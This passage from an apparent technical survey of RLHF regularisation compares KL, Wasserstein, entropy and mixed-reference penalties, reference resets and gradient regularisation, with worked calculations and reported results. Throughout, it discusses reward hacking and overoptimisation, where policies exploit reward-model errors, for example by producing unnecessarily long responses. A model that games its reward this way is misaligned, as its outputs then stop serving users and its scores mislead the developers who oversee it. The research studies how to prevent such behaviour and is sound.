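A short calculation, which isn't in the paper, shows how differently this penalty behaves from KL. For a one-token answer under the exact Wasserstein penalty, each token's reference probability moves to whichever token has the highest reward minus β times the distance. With β at 1, the optimal policies are:

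| Rewards for cat, kitten, table | KL | Wasserstein |
|---|---|---|
| 0, 0.3, 0.3 | 0.75, 0.13, 0.13 | 0, 0.9, 0.1 |
| 0, 0, 1.5 | 0.59, 0.07, 0.33 | 0, 0, 1 |

In the first row, the Wasserstein penalty allows a complete switch from "cat" to "kitten" but none to "table". In the second row, the reward for "table" exceeds its transport cost, so the policy outputs only "table". The cost per unit of probability moved doesn't rise as a token becomes more overproduced, so the penalty is a weak defence against a reward model that greatly overrates something. In longer responses, the costs add up over the tokens.

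### Computing cost and results

Na and colleagues reduce the computation in two ways. They keep distances only between each token and its 512 nearest neighbours, and treat all other pairs as infinitely far apart. At each position, they keep the sampled token and each model's 128 most likely tokens, and combine the rest into one token. With a 2-billion-parameter model, 1,000 training steps took 4.59 hours instead of 4.48. Peak memory rose more, from 64 to 79 GB, mostly because of the table of distances.

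They trained Gemma-2B with PPO on summarisation and dialogue, choosing β separately for each penalty. They had GPT-4o compare responses to 50 prompts and repeated this five times. The table gives the win rates.

| Penalty | Summaries, against SFT | Summaries, against KL | Dialogue, against SFT | Dialogue, against KL |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Reverse KL | 84.8% | – | 82.8% | – |
| Forward KL | 31.6% | 4.0% | 80.8% | 56.4% |
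| Jensen-Shannon | 54.0% | 20.4% | 74.4% | 42.4% |
| α = 0.5 | 72.4% | 30.4% | 79.2% | 52.4% |
| Total variation | 36.4% | 5.2% | 74.8% | 37.6% |
| Chi-squared | 90.4% | 54.0% | 79.6% | 34.4% |
| Wasserstein | 92.4% | 60.8% | 85.2% | 61.6% |

WPR's advantage over KL was smaller with other models, at 56.0% on dialogue with Qwen1.5-1.8B-Chat and 53.2% on summaries with Gemma-7B. If the Gemma-7B figure also comes from 250 comparisons, chance could easily explain it. CodeGemma-7B solved 8.8% of programming problems at the first attempt when trained with WPR, 8.3% with KL and 7.8% with SFT alone.

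The comparison with other f-divergences is unfair to them. Na and colleagues attribute their poor results to exploding probability ratios, but the printed penalty has the same kind of error as the one in f-DPO's PPO experiments. It uses $f(u)/u$ where it should use $f'(u)$. For forward KL, a token at half its reference probability gets a penalty of 1.39β, and one at twice its reference probability gets a bonus of 0.35β. Both push the policy further from the reference model. The other f-divergences also penalise tokens that the policy already produces too rarely. Reverse KL is unaffected because its $f(u)/u$ and $f'(u)$ differ only by a constant.

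It's also unclear how much of WPR's gain comes from meaning. Its penalty had a correlation of 0.92 with the KL penalty during training and tended to be more lenient. Its correlation with an automatic measure of similarity in meaning was higher than KL's but still low, at 0.22 against 0.17 on summaries and 0.17 against 0.02 on dialogue. WPR is also sensitive to the number of Sinkhorn steps used to compute the penalty, and reducing them from ten to five cut its win rate against KL on summaries from 60.8% to 32.8%. The experiments cover a single round of RLHF, so they don't show how the penalty behaves over repeated rounds.

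### Preference collapse

Xiao, Li and colleagues (2024), in *On the Algorithmic Bias of Aligning Large Language Models with RLHF*, object to KL for a different reason. They argue that on matters of taste or opinion, a model's answers should reflect how many people hold each view. For example, a restaurant chain that asks a model whether to add a vegan or a spicy meat dish needs to know whether customers' preferences split 90 to 10 or 20 to 80.

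Suppose 60% of people prefer response A and 40% prefer response B. Under the Bradley-Terry model, A's reward is $\log(0.6/0.4)$, or about 0.41, above B's. The KL-penalised policy multiplies the reference model's odds by $1.5^{1/\beta}$. If it produces only these two responses, A's share is:

| A's share under the reference model | KL, β = 1 | KL, β = 0.1 |
|---|---|---|
| 10% | 14.3% | 86.5% |
| 50% | 60.0% | 98.3% |
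| 90% | 93.1% | 99.8% |

The result is right only if the reference model has no preference and β = 1. The reward model in this example is perfect, so better labels wouldn't help. Other f-divergences also start from the reference model's odds, so they have the same bias. Xiao and colleagues call the extreme case, in which the policy almost never gives the minority's answer, preference collapse. This is different from alignment collapse, which is discussed later.

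Uneven odds are normal because every extra token lowers a response's probability. If each token has a probability of about one half, a response ten tokens longer is about 1,000 times less likely. Xiao and colleagues found that, for random pairs of responses from Llama-2-7B, the reference model's share for one response was usually close to 0 or 1, while the reward model's shares were spread much more evenly.

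### Why an entropy term gives the right shares

Their remedy, preference-matching RLHF, replaces the KL penalty with a bonus of $-\log\pi(y)$, whose average is the entropy of the policy. "Matching" here refers to shares of preferences and has nothing to do with matching losses. The objective is

$$J(\pi) = \sum_y \pi(y)\,\big(r(y) - \log\pi(y)\big).$$

Let $S = \sum_y e^{r(y)}$ and $p(y) = e^{r(y)}/S$. This is the KL-penalised objective with β = 1 and no reference model, so the same proof gives

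$$J(\pi) = \log S - \mathrm{KL}(\pi\,\|\,p),$$

which is largest when $\pi = p$. The odds of A against B are then $e^{r(A)-r(B)}$, exactly as in the Bradley-Terry model. With rewards of 0.41 and 0, a policy that always gives A scores 0.41, an even split scores 0.896, and a 60/40 split scores the maximum, 0.916.

Xiao and colleagues also prove that no other bonus works, if it depends only on the response's probability. For a bonus $R(\pi)$, the objective is best when $r + R(\pi) + \pi R'(\pi)$ has the same value for every response. Matching requires $r = \log\pi$ plus a constant, so the derivative of $\pi R(\pi)$ must be $-\log\pi$ plus a constant. Integrating gives

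$$R(\pi) = -\log\pi + C_1 + \frac{C_2}{\pi}.$$

The two constants add a fixed amount to the objective and don't affect the optimum.

*Fusing Rewards and Preferences in Reinforcement Learning* (2025) derives a similar link from the other direction. If preferences follow the Bradley-Terry model, the policy that minimises the paper's preference loss also maximises an entropy-regularised objective.

The weight on the entropy has to be exactly 1 on the reward model's original scale. Doubling the rewards, for instance when normalising them, would turn 60/40 into 69/31. With the right weight, the target stays the same however many rounds of RLHF the developer runs. Under KL with β = 1, replacing the reference model after each round would raise A from 50% to 98.3% in ten rounds.

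Another difficulty is that the theorem applies to individual texts, while people care about the opinions those texts express. Suppose one response recommends coffee and three differently worded responses recommend tea. If 60% of people prefer the coffee response to any one of the others, the matched policy recommends coffee only a third of the time. Token distances address a small part of this problem, since they measure similarity between words but not between sentences.

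### The conditional version for fluent text

The entropy bonus also rewards nonsense. OPT-1.3B, a small language model, has a vocabulary of 50,272 tokens, which allows about $10^{47}$ strings of ten tokens. Even if the reward model scored each of them 20 points below a good answer, their combined weight in $S$ would be about $10^{38}$ times that of the good answer. In the experiments, OPT-1.3B's perplexity (a measure of how unpredictable its text is) was 2,344 with the plain entropy bonus and about 7 with KL. Llama-2-7B was less affected, with a perplexity of 7.15 with the entropy bonus and 5.48 with KL, but one of its answers repeated the word "thank" many times.

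Conditional preference matching treats a response as normal text if the reference model gives it a probability of at least α. The bonus for normal text is $-\log\pi(y)$, as before. For any other response it is $-\log\frac{\pi(y)}{\pi_{\text{ref}}(y)}$, which is the KL penalty with β = 1. The optimal policy is proportional to $e^{r(y)}$ for responses at or above the threshold and to $\pi_{\text{ref}}(y)\,e^{r(y)}$ for those below it. The shares are therefore correct among normal responses, and text with low probability under the reference model remains unlikely.

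The experiments set α between 0.1 and 0.5. Almost no response of ordinary length has a probability that high as a whole, so the code presumably applied the threshold to each token. If so, the theorem guarantees correct shares only between responses whose tokens all pass the threshold.

### Experiments with preference matching

The 2024 experiments used Llama-2-7B and OPT-1.3B, both old and small by current standards, with PPO and Anthropic's helpfulness and harmlessness data. For pairs of responses, Xiao and colleagues measured the KL divergence between the policy's shares and the reward model's, which they call the preference matching divergence. It is zero when the shares match perfectly. The table shows the settings behind their headline improvements of 29% and 41%. Here β divides the reward.

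| Model | Method | Matching divergence | Length in tokens | Perplexity | Entropy |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-2-7B, β = 1 | KL | 2.23 | 108 | 4.82 | 1.05 |
| | Conditional, α = 0.3 | 1.57 | 254 | 5.64 | 0.79 |
| OPT-1.3B, β = 0.1 | KL | 1.16 | 110 | 6.81 | 1.85 |
| | Conditional, α = 0.5 | 0.68 | 229 | 7.08 | 1.71 |

The conditional version had a lower divergence than the KL penalty at every setting, but the match was still poor. Llama's average divergence was 1.57, while a policy that always gave the minority answer to a question with a 60/40 split would have a divergence of 0.92.

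Responses also became about twice as long, and the reported entropy fell even though the method rewards entropy. Xiao and colleagues suggest that the policy concentrates on responses above the threshold. The added length could also explain the drop. The reported entropies are too small for whole responses and look like averages per token. If so, Llama's total entropy rose from about 113 to about 201, because each extra token adds to the entropy bonus. The longer responses are an unintended side effect of the objective.

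In a closely related later test, *Failure Modes of Maximum Entropy RLHF*, Çağatan and Akgün (2025) trained Pythia models on summarisation with an entropy bonus and no reference model. They divided the bonus by the response's length to remove the incentive for long answers. At a learning rate of $10^{-6}$, where KL-penalised training works well, every model overoptimised its reward model, whatever the weight on the entropy bonus. At lower rates, the models with 1 billion and 6.9 billion parameters trained stably, but the 2.8-billion model did worse than its SFT model. The 1-billion model did about as well without the bonus, so the low learning rate probably kept it stable. Entropy tended to rise in the runs that overoptimised.

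Çağatan and Akgün ran each setting once and didn't measure preference shares. They also divided the entropy bonus by length, which makes it far weaker than matching preference shares requires. They didn't test the conditional version, which keeps a KL penalty on unlikely text. Still, their results suggest that entropy can't replace a reference model as protection against reward hacking.

### When matching is the wrong aim

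If 70% of labellers choose the correct answer to a factual question and 30% choose a popular misconception, a matched policy repeats the misconception 30% of the time. A KL-penalised policy with β = 0.1 and a reference model that gives both answers equal probability would repeat it about once in 5,000 answers. Here the developer wants the policy to collapse onto one answer. Xiao and colleagues accept this, and ask for matching only on prompts where the answer depends on personal opinion. The developer would then need a reliable way to identify those prompts.

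A 60/40 split can also come from noisy labels rather than a difference of opinion. *AI Alignment From Social Choice Perspectives* (2026) treats labels as samples from a population's preferences, and notes that the Bradley-Terry model corresponds to adding random noise from a Gumbel distribution. The same split could come from a population in which 60% always prefer A, or from people who all slightly prefer A and sometimes choose B by mistake. Matching the split makes sense for the divided population, but if everyone prefers A, the policy should always give A. One label per person isn't enough to tell which case applies. Asking the same people to judge the same pair again would help, because noisy labellers would often change their answers.

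## Choosing the reference model: fixed, reset, averaged or mixed

All the penalties so far, except the plain entropy bonus, measure distance from a reference model, and each round of iterated RLHF produces a new policy that could serve as the reference. A developer can keep the SFT model throughout, switch to the previous round's policy, use a moving average of the policy's weights, or combine several models. This choice can affect the policy's final distance from its starting point more than β does.

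### Keeping the starting model

If the SFT model stays the reference, the penalty limits total drift however many rounds the developer runs. The optimal policy must do at least as well on the penalised objective as the reference model, whose penalty is zero. Rearranging gives

$$\mathrm{KL}(\pi^*\,\|\,\pi_{\text{ref}}) \le \frac{1}{\beta}\Big(\mathbb{E}_{\pi^*}[r] - \mathbb{E}_{\text{ref}}[r]\Big).$$

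If rewards lie between 0 and 1 and β is 0.1, the KL divergence of the optimal policy from the SFT model can't exceed 10. This limit holds in every round, even if each round has a new reward model.

This limit has a drawback in later rounds. The newest labels are usually for the latest policy's responses, so the newest reward model is probably most reliable near that policy. A fixed reference pulls the policy back towards the SFT model's responses, which may be rare in the newest data. If a much better policy lies beyond the limit, more rounds of training won't reach it.

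### Resetting the reference after each round

In a reference reset, the developer replaces the reference model with the current policy. Suppose training finds the exact optimum in every round and the reward doesn't change. Round $k$ then gives

$$\pi_k(y) \propto \pi_{k-1}(y)\,e^{r(y)/\beta}.$$

Substituting the same formula for $\pi_{k-1}$, then for $\pi_{k-2}$ and so on back to the starting model $\pi_0$, gives

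$$\pi_k(y) \propto \pi_0(y)\,e^{k\,r(y)/\beta} = \pi_0(y)\,\exp\!\left(\frac{r(y)}{\beta/k}\right).$$

So $k$ rounds with resets lead to the same policy as one round with the penalty strength divided by $k$. Ackermann, Noukhovitch and colleagues use this result as their baseline prediction in *Gradient Regularization Mitigates Reward Hacking in Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2026).

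In the REBEL example, two rounds with β at 1 give response C a probability of 0.612, the same as one round with β at 0.5. The first round moves the policy by a KL of 0.26 and the second by 0.21, but the final policy's KL from the starting model is 0.92, about twice their sum. A developer who monitors only the KL from the current reference would therefore underestimate the total drift.

In iterated RLHF the reward model usually changes between rounds. After k rounds of resets, the exponent is the sum of all the rewards divided by β, which equals their average divided by β/k. Resets therefore combine the reward models from all rounds without the developer having to store them. Unrelated mistakes in these models partly cancel, but if every model overrates the same kind of response, the effect builds up with each round.

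The β/k result depends on reverse KL. Under chi-squared, two rounds at β = 1 give response C a probability of 0.47, while one round at β = 0.5 gives it 0.36. Repeated resets also undo the main advantage of chi-squared, which is its limit on the probability ratio. At β = 0.1, χPO's limit of 11 would become $11^5$, or about 161,000, after five rounds.

Some methods reset the reference for convenience. Advantage-weighted regression (AWR) trains a policy to imitate its own past samples, with more weight on the better ones. *Fine-Tuning Language Models with Advantage-Induced Policy Alignment* (2023) explains that the original target multiplies the first-round policy by the exponential of the advantage. AWR uses the previous round's policy instead, so it can approximate the target with fresh samples from that policy. This simplifies the algorithm but removes the limit on total drift.

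ProRL is a 2025 method for long training runs on reasoning problems. According to Ackermann and colleagues, it resets the reference model when the reward stops rising, because by then the KL penalty has grown large enough to outweigh the reward. If resetting only helped by weakening the penalty, a smaller KL coefficient β from the start would work just as well.

### Why resets can beat a smaller β

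Wang's comparison of moving and fixed anchors in ADPO did not show whether the moving anchor helped only by weakening the penalty. Ackermann and colleagues tested this directly. They trained models to summarise Reddit posts, and a large reward model supplied both the preference labels and the gold reward. They trained a smaller reward model on about 278,000 labelled pairs and then trained the policy against it with a version of GRPO. In the runs with resets, they changed the reference every 200 steps.

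One comparison, using the 1-billion-parameter Pythia model, was between β = 0.3 with resets and β = 0.06 without. By the β/k result, the two should match after five rounds. At step 1,200, one round later, both policies had similar scores under the trained reward model, but the gold reward was significantly higher with resets. No fixed β matched resets on the trade-off between gold reward and KL from the starting model.

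The table gives the share of comparisons in which the gold model preferred the policy's summary to a reference summary.

| Method | Pythia 1B | Pythia 2.8B | Qwen2.5 0.5B | Qwen2.5 1.5B |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| SFT | 17.8% | 25.6% | 16.4% | 28.1% |
| GRPO, fixed reference | 62.2% | 68.5% | 54.1% | 82.5% |
| GRPO, resets | 78.1% | 76.4% | 70.2% | 82.0% |
| DPO, fixed reference | 45.9% | 68.0% | 48.5% | 71.6% |
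| DPO, resets | 45.5% | 66.6% | 49.7% | 73.4% |

With GRPO, resets raised the win rate by 8 to 16 percentage points for three of the four models and made almost no difference for the fourth. With DPO, they made little difference for any model.

They also tried keeping the original reference and lowering β during training, using β/i in round $i$. This has the same optimum as resets if each round is optimized exactly. It did better than a constant β but not as well as resets. The paper attributes the difference to resets keeping the policy near the good region it found in the previous round, which a schedule doesn't ensure.

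A short calculation, which isn't in the paper, makes this more precise. The objective with resets can be rewritten in terms of the starting model:

$$\mathbb{E}_\pi\!\left[r + \beta\log\frac{\pi_{k-1}}{\pi_0}\right] - \beta\,\mathrm{KL}(\pi\,\|\,\pi_0).$$

If every earlier round was exact, the added log-ratio term equals $(k-1)\,r$ plus a constant, and the whole objective is $k$ times the scheduled one. This difference in scale has little effect with the Adam optimiser used in these experiments. In practice, earlier rounds are not exact, and the added term contains only the part of the reward that the policy has already learned.

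Suppose the reward model overrates a response by 1 point, but training hasn't yet made that response more likely. In the fifth round, with β at 0.3, the optimum with resets multiplies the response's odds by $e^{1/0.3}$, or about 28. The schedule's β is 0.06 by then, so its optimum multiplies them by $e^{1/0.06}$, or about 17 million. Resets give the policy much less incentive to pursue a newly discovered high-scoring response. This protection is temporary, because each later round multiplies the odds again.

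The match may also be inexact because the experiments put a standard software library's default KL estimate in the loss. If that default is GRPO's usual estimator, $k_3$, its gradient is that of forward KL, for which the β/k result isn't exact. In the three-response example, two rounds of forward KL at β = 1 give C a probability of 0.71, compared with 0.69 for one round at β = 0.5. This difference is too small to account for the gains.

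### Flat regions of the reward

Ackermann and colleagues offer another explanation, based on how sharply the reward changes around the trained policy. If true quality changes smoothly with meaning, a reward model that gives very different scores to two responses with almost the same meaning must be wrong about at least one of them. A policy on a narrow peak of the reward produces many more such pairs than a policy on a broad plateau.

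The paper gives a bound for the resulting error. Let $m$ be the largest true difference in reward between two similar responses, $K$ a larger gap in the reward model's scores, and $P$ the probability that two responses from the policy are similar but have scores more than $K$ apart. The reward model's logistic loss then exceeds the best possible loss by at least

$$2\big(\sigma(K) - \sigma(m)\big)^2 P.$$

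If $K$ is 3, $m$ is 0.5 and $P$ is 10%, this comes to only 0.022. Under the bound, sharp peaks imply an inaccurate reward model, but a plateau doesn't imply an accurate one, because the reward model can overrate a broad class of responses. The part of the proof that links flatness in the policy's weights to flatness in its responses assumes continuous actions with normally distributed noise, which language models don't have.

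The measurements fit this account, in which resets help by letting the policy settle onto a plateau before it moves on. After each reset, the gradient became large and the reward rose quickly. Once the reward levelled off, the gradient shrank. The sharpness of the reward, measured by randomly perturbing the policy's weights, fell too, as did the reward model's loss on fresh responses with gold labels. Longer intervals between resets were also generally better, though 400-step intervals took too much computation to use throughout. But because all these quantities changed together, the runs don't show that flatness caused the improvement.

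If flatness is what matters, a developer can reward it directly. Gradient regularisation removes the KL penalty and instead subtracts a multiple of the gradient's squared norm from the objective.

1. The policy generates responses, and the code computes the gradient of the training loss, $g_1$.
2. The code shifts the weights slightly, by $\varepsilon g_1$, and computes the gradient again on the same responses. Call this $g_2$.
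3. It restores the weights and updates them with $g_1 + \gamma\,(g_2-g_1)/\varepsilon$ in place of $g_1$.

The difference between the gradients is large where the reward curves sharply, and γ sets how much weight that difference gets. In the paper's mathematics runs, the policy update took 150 milliseconds instead of 60, but generating the responses took 7.4 seconds, so the method added little to the total time. The gradient is zero at an exact maximum, however sharp the peak, so the method can only influence which maximum the policy approaches. It relies on random variation between batches to keep the policy off narrow peaks.

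The next experiments used AlpacaFarm's instructions and Qwen2.5 models. GPT-4.1 Nano, a small OpenAI model, provided both the preference labels and the final judgements. The table gives win rates against reference responses.

| Regularisation | 0.5B | 1.5B | 3B |
|---|---|---|---|
| SFT model | 12.8% | 20.6% | 26.3% |
| None | 12.8% | 21.7% | 44.2% |
| KL, fixed reference | 16.9% | 27.6% | 52.8% |
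| KL, resets | 17.4% | 27.1% | 49.2% |
| Gradient regularisation | 18.5% | 29.2% | 59.2% |

Here resets had no clear advantage over an ordinary KL penalty with a fixed reference. For the 1.5-billion-parameter model, the whole pipeline ran three times, with new SFT and reward models each time. The averages were 30.4% for the fixed reference, 30.6% for resets and 32.6% for gradient regularisation. Results for the fixed reference alone ranged from 25.1% to 38.5%, so three runs are too few to establish a difference of 2 points. Resets did best in the run with the most accurate reward model and worst in the run where every method scored lowest.

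Gradient regularisation had a larger advantage when a language model judged answers to school mathematics problems. With a 1.5-billion-parameter judge, the smallest policy reached a true accuracy of 41.0% under gradient regularisation, 24.2% under a KL penalty and 20.7% with neither. The paper reused settings from the earlier experiments for these tests, so a better β might have narrowed the gap.

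### Updating the reference during preference optimisation

Resets can also happen many times within one round. Gorbatovski, Shaposhnikov and colleagues (2024), in *Learn Your Reference Model for Real Good Alignment*, apply them to DPO, IPO and Kahneman-Tversky optimization (KTO), a related method that weighs losses more heavily than gains. They call the results TR-DPO, TR-IPO and TR-KTO, where TR stands for "trust region". There are two ways to update the reference:

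- A hard update copies the policy's weights into the reference model every τ steps.
- A soft update moves the reference part of the way towards the policy after every step, setting its weights to $a$ times the policy's plus $1-a$ times its own.

Their motivation is likelihood displacement. They suspect that a policy that has begun to lose probability on the labelled responses has difficulty recovering because the DPO loss flattens as the margin grows. Resetting the reference model returns the margin to zero. With β at 0.05, the gradient factor for a pair with a margin of 60 is $\sigma(-3)$, or about 0.05, and the reset raises it back to 0.5.

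The stronger gradient doesn't necessarily reverse the displacement, since the DPO loss still depends only on the margin. Resetting the reference model also makes the lowered probabilities the new starting point. But in a small simulated problem, ordinary DPO moved probability to responses outside the dataset, while both versions of TR-DPO moved it away from those responses and towards the preferred ones.

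Each new method was compared with its original on dialogue and summarisation, using Pythia models of 2.8, 6.9 and 12 billion parameters and GPT-4 as the judge. Hard updates every 512 steps won more comparisons than they lost in 15 of the 18 settings, and soft updates with $a = 0.6$ did so in 10, though each setting had only 500 comparisons. Hard updates seem to help on these tasks, but the evidence for soft updates is weak.

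The gains were larger with Llama-3 8B. The table gives length-corrected win rates on AlpacaEval 2 for two starting points: the base model after supervised fine-tuning on dialogues, and Meta's instruction-tuned version.

| Method | Base, fixed | Base, soft | Base, hard | Instruct, fixed | Instruct, soft | Instruct, hard |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| DPO | 18.2% | 27.3% | 27.7% | 40.3% | 43.5% | 42.8% |
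| IPO | 14.4% | 29.5% | 28.1% | 35.6% | 43.6% | 42.6% |
| KTO | 14.2% | 14.7% | 16.5% | 33.1% | 37.9% | 41.3% |

These runs used $a = 0.8$ and τ = 32. On Arena-Hard, a benchmark of difficult prompts, the improvements were mostly smaller, from about 2 to 5 points, and on the instruction-tuned model TR-DPO with hard updates scored slightly lower than DPO (32.4% against 32.6%). The figures for the fixed references come from another paper whose set-up Gorbatovski and colleagues reproduced, so small differences in training could account for part of the gap.

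At these settings the soft update hardly restrains the policy. With $a = 0.6$, the reference trails the policy by two-thirds of a step on average, and with $a = 0.8$ by a quarter of a step. The margin therefore stays close to zero, and DPO pushes every pair apart at nearly full strength throughout training. IPO loses its finite target because the target moves with the reference. Only the learning rate and the number of steps limit how far the policy drifts. The good results with Llama suggest that these limits were enough for a short run on a fixed dataset, but they don't show that the same approach would be safe over many rounds.

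Gorbatovski and colleagues acknowledge that their methods move further from the SFT model, but argue that the distance does less harm. They trained a 2.8-billion-parameter model with a range of β values and had GPT-4 rate the responses for qualities such as coherence and helpfulness. At low KL from the SFT model, the original methods and the versions with an updated reference got similar ratings. As KL rose, quality fell sooner under the original methods. Lowering β therefore did not match the effect of updating the reference, which agrees with what Ackermann and colleagues found for GRPO. The two groups' results differ for DPO itself, which Ackermann and colleagues found barely improved with resets on summarisation. They speculate that resets help by steering the policy away from sharp peaks in a reward model, and DPO has no separate reward model.

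### Moving averages of the weights

A soft update with a small $a$ behaves differently, because the reference then follows the policy slowly. This is an exponential moving average, and *EMA Policy Gradient* uses one as the anchor for reinforcement learning. When the policy's weights θ are close to the anchor's weights θ′, the gradient of the KL penalty is approximately

$$F\,(\theta - \theta'),$$

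where $F$, the Fisher information matrix, measures how strongly the model's output probabilities respond to changes in its weights. The penalty acts like a spring between the policy and its anchor.

Suppose the policy's weights move by the same amount $v$ at every step. After each step the anchor closes a fraction $a$ of the gap, which settles at

$$\frac{1-a}{a}\,v.$$

With $a = 0.01$, the anchor is 99 steps behind the policy. If the policy moves twice as fast, the gap and the pull both double. If the policy stops, the anchor catches up and the pull disappears. A moving average therefore limits how fast the policy drifts, but given enough training it permits the same total drift as resets. It avoids the sudden drop in the penalty that follows a hard reset.

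WARP (Ramé et al., 2024) combines a moving-average anchor with two other kinds of averaging. It merges the weights of several separately trained policies, then moves the result part of the way back towards the starting model before the next round. Unlike the moving anchor, this last step reduces the total drift from the starting model.

Averaging two models' weights differs from averaging their probabilities, and if the networks were unrelated, the result would usually be useless. Gorbatovski and colleagues justify averaging the weights of the policy and the reference by pointing out that both start from the same weights.

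### Mixing the starting and current policies

A developer who wants a moving reference and a limit on total drift can penalise distance from two models at once. He and colleagues give weight α to the starting model $\pi_0$ and weight $1-\alpha$ to the current policy $\pi_t$. Both penalties average over the same policy, so their logarithms combine:

$$\alpha\,\mathrm{KL}(\pi\|\pi_0) + (1-\alpha)\,\mathrm{KL}(\pi\|\pi_t) = \sum_y \pi(y)\log\frac{\pi(y)}{\pi_0(y)^{\alpha}\,\pi_t(y)^{1-\alpha}}.$$

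Dividing the denominator by its sum over all responses, $C$, turns it into a probability distribution, the geometric mixture of the two models. The combined penalty is the KL divergence from that mixture minus $\log C$, which doesn't depend on π. Two penalties therefore act exactly like one penalty with a blended reference, and the optimal policy is

$$\pi^*(y) \propto \pi_0(y)^{\alpha}\,\pi_t(y)^{1-\alpha}\,e^{A(y)/\beta},$$

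where $A$ is the advantage.

The total drift under repeated exact rounds follows from this formula, though the paper doesn't include this derivation. If the reward stays the same, every policy has the form $\pi_0\,e^{c\,r/\beta}$, and each round replaces $c$ with $(1-\alpha)c + 1$. The value of $c$ starts at zero and rises towards a limit of $1/\alpha$. In the long run, the mixture is equivalent to a fixed reference with a penalty strength of $\alpha\beta$. The next table shows the effect on response C in the three-response example with $\beta = 1$.

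| Reference | C after 1 round | After 2 | After 10 | Limit |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Starting model | 0.318 | 0.318 | 0.318 | 0.318 |
| Mixture, α = 0.5 | 0.318 | 0.467 | 0.612 | 0.612 |
| Mixture, α = 0.1 | 0.318 | 0.585 | 0.994 | 0.9998 |
| Previous policy | 0.318 | 0.612 | 0.9998 | 1 |

So α controls the total drift, and β controls the size of each step. A small α gives only weak protection against drift. He and colleagues use α = 0.1 and β = 0.05 in their tests, which gives a long-run penalty strength of 0.005.

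They first added both penalties to PPO and trained on Anthropic's helpfulness data. One version dropped PPO's clipping and the other kept it. Qwen2-72B-Instruct judged 1,000 test responses.

| Method | Reward | Win rate against starting model | Win rate against PPO |
|---|---|---|---|
| PPO | 9.07 | 80.9% | – |
| Dual penalties, no clipping | 9.52 | 88.4% | 58.5% |
| Dual penalties with clipping | 9.58 | 90.4% | 60.4% |

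Both versions also reached higher rewards than PPO at the same KL. He and colleagues attribute this to removing the conflict between PPO's two limits. But the version with clipping did best even though it kept the limit on each update, so the weaker pull towards the starting model is a more likely reason.

Their main method, dual-regularised advantage regression (DAR), replaces PPO with weighted imitation. The current policy generates several responses to a prompt, and training raises the log-probability of each in proportion to

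$$\left(\frac{\pi_0(y)}{\pi_t(y)}\right)^{\alpha} e^{A(y)/\beta}.$$

When α is zero, this is AWR anchored to the previous policy. The first factor restores the pull towards the starting model by giving less weight to responses that have become more likely than they were under that model. For a response with a log-ratio of 25, the factor is 0.08 at α = 0.1 but about one in 70 billion at α = 1, so a large α would leave almost nothing to learn from. DAR also caps the product of the two factors to stop a few responses from dominating, and a cap of 20 worked best.

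With Qwen2-7B, DAR won 92.4% of comparisons against the starting model, averaged over summarisation, helpfulness and harmlessness, and GRPO, the next best method, won 85.2%. Most of the difference came from summarisation, where DAR won 98.3% and GRPO 83.0%. On harmlessness, they won 85.8% and 85.5%. With a reward model trained on human preferences, DAR won 54.2% of length-corrected AlpacaEval comparisons with the starting model, against 52.3% for the best of the other methods.

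DAR also appears to reach higher rewards at a lower KL, but its KL isn't comparable with the other methods'. The paper plots DAR against the weighted combination of its two KL divergences. With α at 0.1, that combination counts only a tenth of the distance from the starting model, plus most of the small distance from the current policy. The other methods' KL counts the full distance from the starting model.

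The tests of different α values are more informative about the choice of reference. As α, the weight on the starting model, decreased, responses scored better and became longer. At α = 0, where nothing kept the policy close to the starting model, responses became unnecessarily long, and 8% had no end-of-text marker. He and colleagues describe this as reward hacking. A small α prevented it, at least within one training run.

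### Several fixed references

The same algebra works for any number of reference models. Aminian, Asadi and colleagues (2025), in *Theoretical Analysis of KL-regularized RLHF with Multiple Reference Models*, prove that with weights $\alpha_i$ that add up to 1, the exact solution under reverse KL is

$$\pi^*(y) \propto e^{r(y)/\beta}\,\prod_i \pi_{\text{ref},i}(y)^{\alpha_i}.$$

With forward KL, the weighted arithmetic average of the references, $\sum_i \alpha_i\,\pi_{\text{ref},i}(y)$, replaces the single reference in the solution. Earlier work had solved only an approximate version of the reverse-KL problem. In that version, the combined reference is proportional to the harmonic mean of the reference models.

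The difference matters most for responses that only one model produces. Suppose the usual reference gives A, B and C probabilities of 0.5, 0.4 and 0.1, and a second one gives 0.6, 0.399 and 0.001. With equal weights, the combined references are:

| Combination | A | B | C |
|---|---|---|---|
| Average (forward KL) | 0.550 | 0.400 | 0.051 |
| Geometric mixture (reverse KL) | 0.572 | 0.417 | 0.010 |
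| Harmonic mean (earlier approximation) | 0.576 | 0.422 | 0.002 |

Under the geometric mixture, a single model can almost rule out a response by giving it a very low probability. This suits a developer who wants the policy to produce only text that is reasonably likely under every reference, for instance when one reference was trained to be cautious. The average suits a developer who wants to combine the abilities of several specialised models, because a response needs to be likely under only one of them. Since the references don't change, total drift stays limited as it does with a single fixed reference, but it is measured from the mixture.

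The geometric mixture is easy to use as a penalty, because the code can subtract β times the weighted average of the log-ratios to the references without normalising the mixture. Sampling from it is harder, because the normalising constant is a sum over every possible response. Aminian and colleagues assume that the preference data come from the mixture, which is hard to satisfy in practice. An arithmetic average of the models' distributions is easy to sample from, because the code can pick one model at random and use it to generate the whole response.

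They also give upper bounds on how far the learned policy falls short of the best one after training on $n$ preference pairs. With the penalty included, the bound shrinks as $1/n$ for reverse KL and as $1/\sqrt n$ for forward KL. For reward alone, both bounds shrink as $1/\sqrt n$. Because these are only upper bounds, they don't prove that forward KL learns more slowly. The paper has no experiments, and its theory covers one round with fixed references. Each additional reference model also has to compute log-probabilities for every training response, which adds memory and computation.

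## Anchoring at other stages of the loop

A penalty towards a reference model acts during the policy update. Earlier rounds can also constrain later ones before the update, through the preference data developers keep, how they combine old and new reward models, and the weights the next policy starts from. Wolf and colleagues varied all three in what they describe as the first systematic study of overoptimisation in iterated RLHF.

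### How the main experiment worked

The policy had 410 million parameters, and the reward models had 70 or 160 million. The reward models started from the same base model in every round. The same 7-billion-parameter model labelled the preferences and supplied the gold reward. The instructions came from AlpacaFarm, and most configurations ran with eight random seeds. Four rounds with one seed took about 35 hours on a single GPU, which helps explain why the models were so small.

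Every 300 steps, Wolf and colleagues scored the policy's responses to 2,000 unseen instructions and plotted the gold reward against the KL from the SFT model. In the first round, the gold reward rose and then fell, dropping below zero once the KL passed about 200. By the fourth round, all the versions that restarted from the SFT model kept a positive gold reward at KL values that high, whichever preference data they used. Most methods gained little after the third round, and all of them still overoptimised to some extent.

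### Which preference data to keep

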